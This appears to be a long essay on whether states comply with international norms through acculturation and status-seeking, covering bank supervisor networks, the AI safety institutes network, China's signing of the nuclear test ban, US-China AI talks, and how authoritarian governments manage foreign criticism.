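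In their 2005 reply, Goodman and Jinks describe three ways an empty promise can lead to real change. It gives domestic groups something to use, much as tactical concessions do in the spiral model. It also puts people who endorse a rule in public under pressure to live up to it, an effect the social theorist Jon Elster called the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Finally, their endorsement makes the remaining holdouts feel more isolated.

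The remaining argument is that states learn to give less credit for gestures that take little effort. The first few governments to ratify a treaty may get credit for it. When others see that prisons in those countries have not improved, they give less credit for ratification, and the next government has to pass a law to get the same amount. Later, governments may also have to allow inspections, and eventually to have a good record.

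The weakness of this argument is that it depends on other states continuing to check whether promises are kept. If those states have also made promises they don't keep, they may prefer not to look closely at anyone's prisons, and a ratification will keep its value.

Goodman and Jinks (2008) returned to the objection in *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law*, asking whether acculturation makes non-compliance permanent. They concluded that it generally does not impede deeper reform and will often help it. The first claim is easier to defend, because if a government ratifies a treaty and continues to torture, the treaty has not obviously caused the torture. To show that acculturation helps, they need cases in which shallow reform led to deeper reform that would not otherwise have happened, but a country that reforms in stages might have reformed anyway.

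### How bank supervisors learn to agree

Acculturation ought to be strongest where the same specialists meet often, as they do in transgovernmental networks. In these networks, specialised officials of different states, such as judges, police or competition regulators, cooperate directly and regularly. Anne-Marie Slaughter (1997), a legal scholar, argued that the working parts of states were coming to act separately and forming links with their counterparts abroad. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, for example, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, rather than the State Department, largely handled the American response. The Carnegie Endowment's *Governing Global Economy Through Government Networks* (2000) reports that the two institutions contacted their foreign counterparts to coordinate a cut in interest rates.

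The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the best-known network of this kind. The central bank governors of ten leading economies set it up in late 1974, after banks failed in Germany, Britain and the United States. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions. Its decisions have no legal force, so a standard takes effect only if members write it into their own countries' rules.

Its first major standard, in 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their loans and other assets, weighted by risk. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with $1 billion of ordinary company loans needed $80 million of capital. Home mortgages counted at half their value, so $1 billion of those needed $40 million.

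Bank supervisors who negotiate international rules meet several times a year, read each other's papers, and come to share terms and a view of what a competent supervisor does. A member who arrives with an unexplained exemption for his country's banks has to defend it to people whose help he will need when a bank with branches in several countries gets into trouble. Their respect can also matter to his career, because they choose who chairs working groups and may later recommend him for an international post.

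*Accountability in Global Governance Through Transnational Networks* (Slaughter, 2004) says government networks bring national rules closer together, improve compliance with international agreements and make cooperation easier. The information these networks collect gives them authority, since an official choosing a rule will take seriously a survey of many other countries' approaches to the problem. Slaughter also cites the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who argues that governments often find it easier to agree on treaties once their national rules have converged. Slaughter has since become less hopeful, recalling in strategy+business that she had been "optimistic enough to describe these networks as a kind of panacea".

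It is hard to attribute the 1988 agreement on a capital standard to peer respect. In January 1987 the American and British authorities agreed on a standard of their own. Japanese and other banks then faced the prospect of having to meet it in New York and London, two markets they could not easily leave. That looks like a material inducement for their supervisors to agree, whether or not those supervisors also wanted their counterparts' respect.

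Bank supervisors also have more than one set of peers. *Revolving Doors in International Financial Governance* traced the careers, between 1971 and 2011, of people who worked on the committee's second capital standard, to see whether moving between sectors was linked to prominence in their working teams. An official who expects to work for a bank one day has reason to want bankers' respect too, and bankers may admire an exemption that foreign supervisors dislike.

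Since 2012 the committee's members have checked each other's rules, and several countries amended theirs while being assessed. In December 2014 the committee rated the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", partly because they exempted banks from holding capital against certain risks on derivatives contracts with many of their customers. The EU's own banking authority recommended in 2015 that the EU reconsider the exemption, but national governments and the European Parliament, which had passed it into law, kept it in later revisions. The supervisors seem to have agreed with their foreign colleagues, but they did not control the decision.

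### Are officials socialised at all?

Slaughter hoped that a world order built from networks could "engage, socialize, support and constrain" officials in every country. It is difficult to test whether networks socialise officials because people who like international cooperation are more likely to take international jobs, so their enthusiasm may have come before the job.

The political scientist Liesbet Hooghe looked for socialisation in the European Commission, where it should be easiest to find because officials work full time for an international organisation whose purpose includes defending shared European rules. In *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005), she analysed 1996 and 2002 surveys of the Commission's top permanent officials. If working there changed officials' views, those with more years of service should have supported European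 authority more strongly than newcomers with similar backgrounds.

Support was fairly high, but officials' experience before joining explained more of it than their experience afterwards. Support depended on whether they had worked in a national ministry, which party they were loyal to and how their own country organised political authority. For instance, a Belgian used to power being shared between several levels of government may find it normal to share it with Brussels.

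This makes socialisation seem less likely in networks of national officials, who spend far less time with their foreign colleagues. Jan Beyers found something similar among national representatives in committees of the EU's Council, where member governments negotiate. More contact at the European level did not necessarily make them think of themselves as representing Europe, and their position at home mattered a good deal. Alastair Iain Johnston's study of Chinese diplomats offers more support for socialisation.

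However, Hooghe measured officials' beliefs, and acculturation doesn't require those to change. A supervisor can drop an exemption because she dreads defending it at the next meeting and still think the exemption was sensible. Her answers to a survey about her beliefs would not change.

Researchers have to ask about the pressure itself to detect that. Valentina Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen did so in *Fears of Peers?* (2019), using a survey and interviews with participants in five international reviews where states examine each other's policies. They asked how much pressure each review created from other participating governments (peer pressure) and from outsiders who hear the results (public pressure).

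Participants reported both, but much more in some reviews than in others. The best explanations for the difference were how each review was set up and whether its participants accepted pressure as a proper part of it. The subject of the review, the organisation that ran it, the participants' expertise and how legitimate they thought the process was did not explain it. Officials who think it bad manners to criticise a colleague's government will probably exert little pressure, however expert they are.

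These surveys show that officials notice pressure, which is evidence the theory previously lacked, but participants may exaggerate the importance of a process they give their time to. An official may also be embarrassed during a review that nobody in the cabinet has heard of.

### The network of AI institutes

AI has a young network of this kind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, largely through public institutes that test advanced models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as chair. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, so the network did not follow the advice about broad membership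 where it would matter most.

Its members have run joint tests to learn how to measure models consistently. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model made by the American company Meta, for academic knowledge, multilingual ability and a tendency to invent facts. A second exercise tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

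This work could build a shared professional standard, as the Basel Committee's meetings did. But the exercises examined models and testing methods, not the members' policies. Nobody in the network was responsible for reporting when a government let a company release a model without adequate tests. Officials therefore had little to be embarrassed about compared with those in the peer reviews that Carraro and colleagues studied.

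The institutes' priorities have also changed. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, concentrating on crime and threats to national security and leaving aside bias and freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so an American official who gave way to foreign colleagues on such regulation would be failing at part of the job.

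In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator and the United States still a member. The new name dropped the word "safety", as two of the most important institutes had already done. It may have been a sensible description of the network's work, or a concession to keep the Americans involved. Either way, the group had moved towards the position of its most powerful member, whereas acculturation was supposed to move a reluctant member towards the group.

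The officials can influence mostly technical matters at home. They choose test methods, decide which dangers to examine first, and advise ministers on what they find. If Japanese colleagues show that a British test misses a dangerous ability, the British institute will probably fix the test, as much because its staff are persuaded as because of any wish for respect. Such changes could matter a great deal if a government later relied on the results.

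When they were renamed, neither the British nor the American AI institute had the legal power to stop a model's release, and both depended on companies agreeing to give them access. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can usually punish a bank or restrict its business. Britain's institute is part of the science and technology department, and America's is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the institute's new name and duties. The American institute's staff did not make that decision, though they may have cared what their foreign colleagues thought of it.

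The European Union's member of the network, the AI Office, is closer to enforcement. It is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If colleagues abroad thought the Office's officials were careless, those officials could change how strictly the EU treats a developer. But their power is over companies, and most of the leading ones are American, so the foreign officials they would most need to impress work for a government that wants the EU to regulate less.

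## Do great powers conform in order to be seen as responsible?

Presidents and party leaders usually decide whether their country builds a powerful AI model or lets a company release one, rather than the officials who want their foreign colleagues' respect. Many of these leaders care about their country's rank among other countries. A government that wants others to see it as a responsible great power may give in to criticism even when its critics can't withhold money, weapons or trade.

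### Telling status from self-interest

High status often brings material benefits, and a government may want it only for those. For example, a country that others consult first can shape the rules of trade or banking to suit its own firms. Its leaders may also want status for its own sake, as a professor may want a named chair that carries no extra salary.

Researchers try to separate the two motives by looking for conduct that costs a government more, in material terms, than it gets back. In simplified form, a government conforms when:

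material return − material cost + value of status > 0

Suppose that joining a treaty costs a state 5 in lost weapons and brings it 2 in trade. If it joins anyway, it must value the status at more than 3. But a researcher who overlooked secret aid worth 4 would be wrong, because the state would then have come out ahead by 1 without caring about status at all. (These figures are invented.)

Researchers therefore also look at what officials said to one another in private, and at whether a government conceded more when more states were watching. Larger concessions before a larger audience suggest a concern for reputation, because a bribe is worth the same whether or not others are watching. Even private statements can mislead, since an official may prefer to talk about the nation's image rather than the aid it hopes to keep.

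### Three ways to rise

Larson and Shevchenko (2010) write in *Status Seekers* that, since the end of the Cold War, China and Russia have tried to restore the great-power status they lost through the Tiananmen Square repression and the breakup of the Soviet Union. They base their explanation on social identity theory, a psychological theory that people want their groups to compare well with others. An Air University Press review of their later work defines the strategies open to a group that is unhappy with its rank.

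| Strategy | What the state does | How it is likely to take criticism from leading states |
|---|---|---|
| Social mobility | Copies the leading states so that they will accept it | As a warning that they may keep it out |
| Social competition | Tries to equal or beat them at what gives them their rank | As a sign that they feel threatened |
| Social creativity | Presents a supposed weakness as a strength, or seeks admiration for something else | As a sign that they are using the wrong standard |

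Only mobility, in which a state tries to join a higher-status group, gives its government a reason to do what critics ask. In the 1990s Russia wanted to join the group of rich democracies that became the G8, so those countries' opinion of its reforms mattered. The Soviet Union had earlier competed with the United States in building missiles, and American complaints gave it no reason to build fewer. When the Soviet economy could not keep up, Mikhail Gorbachev tried creativity, offering disarmament and new ideas about security. A state that does this has a reason to meet the standard it has chosen, but not the one its critics prefer.

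In this theory, a state tries mobility when it believes the leading group will let it in. If the group seems closed, the state competes when it thinks the leaders' position is unfair or insecure, and turns to creativity when that position looks solid. International Security's *Prestige Matters*, a policy brief on the 2010 article, concludes that China and Russia are more likely to contribute to global governance when they expect it to raise their prestige. *The Delusion of Peak China* makes a similar argument about rising powers in general, and points out that Japan accepted limits on its navy at the Washington conference of the early 1920s. Japan was allowed three large warships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio as a mark of inferiority, and Japan left the system in the 1930s.

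A state's prospects may also affect whether it conforms. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) links Russia's more confrontational search for status to its declining power, which affects how much risk it will take. China, which is rising, has more to lose from taking risks.

The theory fits people better than it fits countries. A person can leave a low-status group and join a higher-status one, but a country can only imitate higher-status countries. A large country can also use all three strategies at once, by joining a trade body, building aircraft carriers and advertising its own model of development. The labels are therefore safer to apply to particular policies than to whole countries.

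### Why China signed the test ban

The best-known evidence that a great power gave something up for its image concerns nuclear testing. In *Social States*, Johnston examined how Chinese diplomats behaved in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000, looking for cooperation that did not serve China's material power. He distinguishes three processes: persuasion; mimicking, in which newcomers copy others because they don't yet know what else to do; and social influence, in which a government conforms to win the group's approval or avoid its scorn. The last two overlap with acculturation.

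Johnston attributes China's decision on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty mainly to social influence. The 1996 treaty banned nuclear explosions underground, in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, and created a worldwide system to detect them (Johnson 2013, *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*).

China had good reasons to refuse a ban on nuclear tests. It had carried out 45, and the United States more than 1,000. American weapons designers had far more data and better computers, so they could do more without testing. A ban would make it harder for China to develop smaller warheads while leaving the American lead in place.

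Chinese negotiators resisted at first. They wanted to exempt "peaceful" explosions, which engineers once hoped to use for digging canals, but gave this up in June 1996. They also wanted to make inspections hard to start by requiring two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council, or 34 members, to approve each one. The United States preferred a simple majority of 26, and the two countries settled on 30. China tested for the last time on 29 July and signed the treaty in September, on the first day it could.

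Johnston found no side payment or threat of sanctions that could explain this. The Chinese officials and specialists he interviewed cited a great international trend that China could not stand against, and the damage to its image if it wrecked the negotiations. The pressure came partly from developing countries, most of which wanted the ban and which China claimed to speak for. The UN General Assembly voted 158 to three for the treaty, so China would have been in a very small group if it had held out.

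By contrast, China did not join the 1997 treaty banning landmines, and neither did Russia or the United States. A government that fears isolation risks less by refusing when other great powers refuse too.

There are several rival explanations for the test ban:

- **Foreign money.** Japan froze most of its grant aid to China in August 1995 in protest at the tests. But its much larger loans continued, and China tested twice more.
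- **Low cost.** China carried out six tests while the negotiations were under way, and may have learned enough from them to give up testing.
- **India.** The treaty could restrain a neighbour that might otherwise test. China was also among the states that insisted on India's ratification before the treaty could take effect. India had already refused to sign, so China could take credit for signing with little risk that the treaty would soon bind it fully.
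- **Future bargains.** A government that signs may expect others to trust it more in later negotiations, which is Guzman's theory of reputation. Johnston's answer is that the officials he spoke to could not name any particular bargain they had in mind.

The explanation that China gave up little by signing is the hardest to dismiss, because only Chinese weapons designers knew how much more they could have learned from testing. It also explains the timing. It is weaker as an explanation of why China signed at all, since a government that had finished its tests could simply have stopped testing and kept the option to resume. Johnston claims only that material interests do not fully account for the decision, and that claim holds up fairly well against the objections.

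China has still not ratified the treaty. In February 2026 an American official accused it of carrying out a secret test in June 2020, which China denied. If the accusation is true, this is the kind of decoupling researchers found with human rights treaties.

### Responsible by whose standard?

Chinese leaders called their country a responsible great power more often in the late 1990s, when China won praise for not devaluing its currency during the Asian financial crisis. In *Chinese Power and the Idea of a Responsible State* (2001), the political scientist Rosemary Foot pointed out that the meaning of responsibility was changing at the same time. China had accepted an older standard, under which a responsible state joins international organisations, keeps treaties and respects other states' borders, but Western governments were also starting to judge states by how they treated their own citizens.

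China had become much more responsible since the 1970s by the older standard, but it still failed badly by the newer one. Chinese diplomats worked hard to prevent the UN Commission on Human Rights from condemning their country, which suggests that condemnation mattered to them. China also made concessions, such as signing the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998, though it has never ratified it.

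The American official Robert Zoellick urged China in 2005 to become a "responsible stakeholder", and Chinese commentators asked who had the right to define the term. Foot and Andrew Walter later compared how the United States and China behaved in five fields, including climate change and nuclear proliferation. Both countries followed international standards selectively.

In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty that China had signed. The vote was 51 to 48 against, and approval needed a two-thirds majority. Days earlier, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany had taken the unusual step of writing a *New York Times* article urging senators to approve the treaty. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008) describes the vote as a major setback for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Allies condemned the vote but kept their troops and bases where they were.

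President Bill Clinton had wanted the treaty, and observers considered the vote his worst foreign policy defeat. Most Republican senators doubted that the United States could detect cheating or keep its weapons reliable without tests. Neither they nor their voters needed the French president's approval to think of their country as a great power. The United States kept to the moratorium on explosive testing that it had begun in 1992, so critics were condemning its refusal to be bound by the treaty rather than a return to testing. By 2023 some 178 states had ratified the treaty, but its legal status was still in limbo, according to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*.

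### China's bid to lead on AI governance

China has tried to present itself as the responsible power in AI. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for keeping AI under human control and testing systems according to their risk. It also says every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. This last point is an obvious reference to American limits on selling chips to China.

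In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI, as Gokce (2026) reports in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. A year later it existed, at least on paper. Its 29 founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Xi called it an answer to the Global South, meaning broadly the developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, described it as a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, which is the sort of recognition that a state seeking status wants. (Xinhua is China's state news agency, and its report contains no criticism of the project.)

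China has founded a body outside the network of AI safety institutes, with its own headquarters, members and purpose. This is mostly what Larson and Shevchenko call creativity. Western governments can do little to embarrass China there, because it isn't asking them to let it in. A complaint from Indonesia or Kazakhstan would be more awkward for China.

However, many developing countries would like cheap models, training for their engineers and a say in the rules, and they may not ask for restraint. China could please them by giving away powerful models with few safeguards, which would worry people concerned about misuse. Its standing with these countries therefore depends at least as much on sharing AI as on controlling it.

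Critics can quote the initiative's promise of human control, but it sets no figure or deadline, so they would struggle to prove a breach.

### The dialogue with the United States

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to hold regular talks on AI. China's official text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and says they will cover risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid and China had to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

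Both sides paid attention to how the agreement looked. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of AI, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. China kept its own name for the talks. Its foreign ministry said it "respects" the American phrase, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*.

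Chinese officials then used the talks to make a case for their country's place in the world. In October, foreign minister Wang Yi put China level with the United States by saying that the two countries had both the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). A ministry spokesman also called for the UN to have the central role in AI governance (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*), which would appeal to countries that are not part of the talks.

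The governments had scheduled the next exchange for November, which The Korea Times took to mean the presidents' meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi and Trump met there on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which quotes the interview, also reports that the United States had tightened its limits on chip sales to China three days earlier.

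China had a material reason to be friendly. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to stop a spiral of new export controls, and that Trump is Xi's best option. So it is again hard to separate concern for status from self-interest, and the evidence for status is much weaker here than in Johnston's case. There, China accepted a limit on its weapons by signing the test ban. Nothing it is known to have agreed to in Washington or Shenzhen would slow its AI companies, so it gives up almost nothing by joining the talks, and even a small benefit could explain the decision. If China delayed a model or admitted foreign inspectors without getting chips in return, that would be better evidence of concern for its image.

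### Dominance or restraint

The United States already has the high rank that states seek through the strategies Larson and Shevchenko describe, and its official aim is to stay ahead. A January 2025 executive order made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". In November 2026, the website that carried *ICYMI* (2026), a White House press release about Trump's trip to Shenzhen, listed "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities.

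The Trump administration has shown little interest in its standing among the governments that draft international AI principles. It refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, and that September a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. At a press conference after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump instead portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players, with his own country first, and said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

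Criticism from Brazil or Norway hardly affects the United States' place in a contest with China. Chinese criticism might, but each country can dismiss the other's complaints as an attempt to slow it down. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). A government loses no standing in the contest by having few limits on AI if the only rival it recognises also wants few.

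Leading in capability and being known for restraint can therefore be rival routes to status. Suppose a government could make a company test a model for another six months before releasing it. The delay costs the country 10 points of prestige for capability and earns it 20 for restraint. If an audience gives capability a weight of w and restraint the remaining weight, 1 − w, the change in status is:

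change in status = 20 × (1 − w) − 10 × w = 20 − 30w

The delay raises the country's status only if w, the weight an audience gives capability, is below two-thirds. An audience with a weight of 0.3 would rate the country 11 points higher, while one with a weight of 0.8 would rate it 4 points lower. These numbers are invented to illustrate why it matters whose admiration a government wants. The delay can improve its standing at the UN but damage it among people who see AI development as a race.

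The trade-off is different for a country that is behind. Calls for restraint may earn it credit while slowing the leader, so China's appeals for human control fit both its desire for status and its material interest. A leader that feels secure may also be freer to show restraint. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the talks. Chan still thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

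What earns status can change. *Can Status Competition Save the World?* (Freedman, 2025) argues that states may come to compete for status through climate policy if green energy becomes associated with things that already bring prestige, such as advanced technology. Testing AI models could gain prestige in the same way, since it takes rare skills and expensive computers. Before Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If governments boasted about their tests as they do about their models, a foreign report that a country's tests were poor would threaten its claim to technical leadership.

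## How do authoritarian governments keep foreign criticism from hurting them?

A government that foreigners accuse of testing its AI models badly can try to limit the damage by stopping the critics from gathering evidence, hiding their report from its citizens, or persuading people that the critics are hostile or hypocritical. Authoritarian governments can go further than elected ones because they control most newspapers, broadcasters and websites. Most research on how they do this concerns China and human rights.

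Each of the main methods attacks one of the four conditions for a cost. Roughly in the order in which criticism travels, they are:

| Method | Condition it attacks | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping monitors out | Hears | Everyone |
| Censoring reports | Hears | Citizens |
| Publicising selected criticism | Cares, which can turn negative | Citizens |
| Recasting criticism as hostility | Cares, which can turn negative | Citizens |
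| Accusing the critic of the same fault | Cares | Foreign publics |
| Issuing rival reports | Cares, by raising doubts | Both |
| Voting criticism down | Can withhold | Foreign governments and lenders |

None of these makes a government need an audience less. To achieve that, it has to find other lenders, customers or allies.

### Keeping monitors out and reports hidden

North Korea refused to admit the UN commission that investigated its human rights record in 2013. The commission still heard from more than 80 witnesses at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington. Keeping monitors out is therefore more likely to leave a report with less evidence than to prevent it. It also lets the accused government complain that the investigators relied on exiles and never saw the country.

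Once a report exists, the government can try to keep its citizens from reading it. Gruffydd-Jones (2022) gives several Chinese examples in *Hostile Forces*. In 2014 the authorities forbade all websites to report President Barack Obama's call for China to open its internet. When Xi Jinping visited Britain in 2015, protests over human rights made the front pages there. Chinese media covered the visit heavily but left out the protests.

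Censorship can also make it easier for a government to give way. In March 2015 Chinese police detained five feminists who had campaigned on issues such as harassment on public transport. Foreign governments and UN officials demanded their release for over a month. During that time the main state outlets reported almost nothing, and even some Chinese feminists did not hear of the arrests. The police then released the five on bail. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that the Communist Party had little to gain from holding them, and so no need to rally the public behind the arrests.

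He found a similar pattern among 1,199 released political prisoners in an American congressional database. If the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, had written about an arrest, the prisoner was about half as likely to have received bail instead of a trial. He doesn't claim this is a rigorous test, and the newspaper may simply write about the cases the party takes most seriously.

### Why China publicises some of its critics

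Chinese state media often report foreign condemnation in detail. Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011, and found that the *People's Daily* reported 228 of them (17 per cent).

The newspaper was much more likely to report criticism from the United States than from other countries. If every group of countries had issued the same number of criticisms, it would have reported about 46 from other Western countries and 9 from the rest of the world for every 100 from the United States. It also preferred general complaints, and reported only 0.4 per cent of the criticism that contained specific new information about abuses.

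Timing mattered too. In the 28 days after a confrontation between the two countries, the paper reported about five times as much American criticism as at other times. It reported less after Chinese leaders had visited the United States. (The article puts that fall at 166 per cent, which cannot be literally true, since nothing can fall by more than 100 per cent.)

A newspaper may report famous criticisms because readers would hear about them anyway, and ignoring them would hurt its credibility. Criticism that appeared in the *New York Times* was almost twice as likely to appear in the *People's Daily*. But this doesn't explain why Chinese media ignored Turkish ministers who called the crackdown in Urumqi "genocide" in 2009, or why the *People's Daily* described a little-noticed Human Rights Watch report at length in 2012.

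Gruffydd-Jones argues that authoritarian governments pass on foreign criticism to their citizens when it helps the government. Criticism from a rival country can make citizens defensive, as Terman describes, so that they think about the nation instead of the people the police have mistreated, and end up more satisfied than before.

An example with invented numbers shows why a government might prefer this to complete censorship. Suppose half the public reads whatever the press carries. A neutral body publishes new facts that would raise discontent by 8 points among those who read them, and an American official makes a general denunciation that would lower it by 6.

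| What the press carries | Change in discontent across the whole public |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = +1 point |
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the American denunciation | −0.5 × 6 = −3 points |

### Testing the effect on Chinese citizens

Gruffydd-Jones tested the argument in February 2016 with an online survey experiment on 1,200 Chinese people. A third of them read no criticism. The others read a two-sentence report in which a spokeswoman for either the United States or the African Union criticised the state of women's rights in China.

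American criticism made respondents 6.6 percentage points less likely to say that women's rights were not good enough, and 7.7 points less likely to be willing to sign a petition for improvements. Criticism from the African Union had no effect. With about 400 people in each group, the margin of error on a simple difference in percentages is close to 7 points, so the effects of American criticism are near the limit of what the survey could detect. A test on the full four-point scale gave a p-value of 0.02, which is stronger evidence.

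In 2018 he ran a test on another 1,211 people with a more realistic news story, about the authorities closing a women's rights centre. Among those who read a plain version of the story, 47.7 per cent said women's rights were not good enough, compared with 40.4 per cent of people who had read only a general passage about women's organisations, and 67.5 per cent "liked" a social media post calling for the centre to reopen.

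Other respondents read the same facts in a story about American pressure on China to reopen the centre. They were 9.5 points less likely to like the post and 12.4 points less likely to choose a women's group to receive a donation. These drops were larger when the centre had "Tibet" in its name.

The government's reply mattered too. Some respondents also read a counter-narrative, a government's rival account of foreign criticism, that accused the United States of using human rights to threaten China's stability. These respondents were 8.2 points less willing to like the post. Those who instead read that China had told the United States not to interfere were more willing to like it. The accusation of hostile motives seems to have caused the drop, since a plain appeal to sovereignty did not produce one.

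The people who reacted most strongly were patriotic, but also liberal, urban and well educated. Women's rights activists would normally look to such people for support, so American criticism may drive away some of a campaign's most likely allies.

Respondents in both surveys were richer and more urban than the average Chinese citizen, and women's rights are a fairly safe subject in China. A real event in 2011 allowed another test. Obama met the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan spiritual leader, at short notice while Asian Barometer, a survey of political attitudes, was interviewing people across most of China. State newspapers denounced the meeting on their front pages on 17 July.

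Gruffydd-Jones compared the people interviewed in the five days before that date with those interviewed in the five days after, 1,539 in all. Their average rating of how democratic China was rose from 6.64 to 7.2 out of 10. Among more patriotic respondents, the share who considered China democratic rose by 11.4 percentage points. The effect faded within four or five days.

A bomb and knife attack in Xinjiang, which newspapers reported on 19 July, might also have rallied people to the government. But when he moved the dividing line to 20 July, he found almost no difference between the two groups, which makes the attack a less likely cause. The test can't separate the effect of the meeting from that of the state media's coverage of it, which included flattering stories about life in Tibet.

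### When foreign criticism still persuades

The backlash disappears in some conditions. When Gruffydd-Jones added a sentence to the 2016 survey in which the spokeswoman blamed China's leaders and not its people, American criticism no longer had an effect. Respondents who also saw a small Chinese flag were 5.7 points more likely than people who had read no criticism to say that women's rights were not good enough. Perhaps the flag, without an insult to the nation, reminded them that they wanted their country to do better.

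People also accept criticism of a problem that already bothers them. In 2016 Gruffydd-Jones and his assistants interviewed 170 people in an eastern Chinese city about foreign pressure over women's rights, the use of ivory in medicine, or air pollution. Most of those asked about pollution thought the criticism was justified, even when it came from the United States. Few of those asked about ivory had thought about the issue before, and their views depended much more on who was making the criticism. One woman said she would need to look up whether Africa was friendly to China before deciding.

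Chinese media had already failed to turn people against foreign critics of the smog. In 2012 the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* accused the US embassy of interference for publishing hourly readings of Beijing's air quality. Its readers mostly agreed with the embassy, and one asked whether the paper thought people were blind.

Editors can also misjudge which criticism to publicise. In 2015 the *Global Times* attacked an open letter in which eleven Chinese students abroad called for trials over the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Censors removed the article within days. The students were Chinese, so they were hard to portray as a hostile power. The article had also told readers what the letter said, and one of the students called it the letter's best advertisement.

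These findings are less useful to foreign critics than they seem, because state media rarely report the criticism most likely to persuade Chinese citizens. Such criticism comes from neutral countries, blames particular leaders or contains new facts.

### Answering critics abroad

An accused government does not control the newspapers that foreign audiences read, so it has to argue with its critics. A common reply is whataboutism, which means answering an accusation by pointing to the accuser's own misconduct. In May 2021 Belarus forced a passenger plane to land and arrested a dissident on board. Russia replied to Western protests by recalling that the Bolivian president's plane had landed in Vienna in 2013 because of a false suspicion that it was carrying Edward Snowden, who had leaked American secrets.

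In 2021, two political scientists tested how an accused government's reply to American criticism affects public opinion, using a sample of 2,452 American adults. Respondents read that the United States had criticised another country for mistreating refugees or for secretly funding a candidate in a French election. They then read that the accused country had made no comment, denied the charge or pointed to American misconduct (whataboutism). Compared with no comment, whataboutism reduced approval of the American criticism by 18 points and support for economic sanctions by 10.

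The most effective reply was to cite a recent, similar American misdeed. Citing similar conduct from decades earlier reduced approval by 13 points and support for sanctions by 9. An unrelated charge, about torture, reduced approval by only 7 points and had no clear effect on support for sanctions. Replies from Russia and Germany had similar effects. In a second experiment, with 3,200 people, American officials dismissed the charge, justified the conduct or promised to do better, but none of these responses reversed the effect.

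Respondents read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the American misconduct, so the experiments can't show how well a false or exaggerated charge would work.

Whataboutism may also have unwanted effects at home. Chinese media report American racism at length, and another study by Gruffydd-Jones found that American rights abuses increase support for minority rights in China (summarised in PoliSciData's *U.S. Rights Abuses Strengthen Support for Minority Rights in China*). Chinese citizens who read that discrimination is shameful in America may conclude that it is shameful in China too.

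Since about 2000, China has also issued a yearly report on human rights in the United States, usually soon after the US State Department publishes its report on China. A rival report gives sympathetic governments something to cite and makes less attentive readers think the facts are in dispute.

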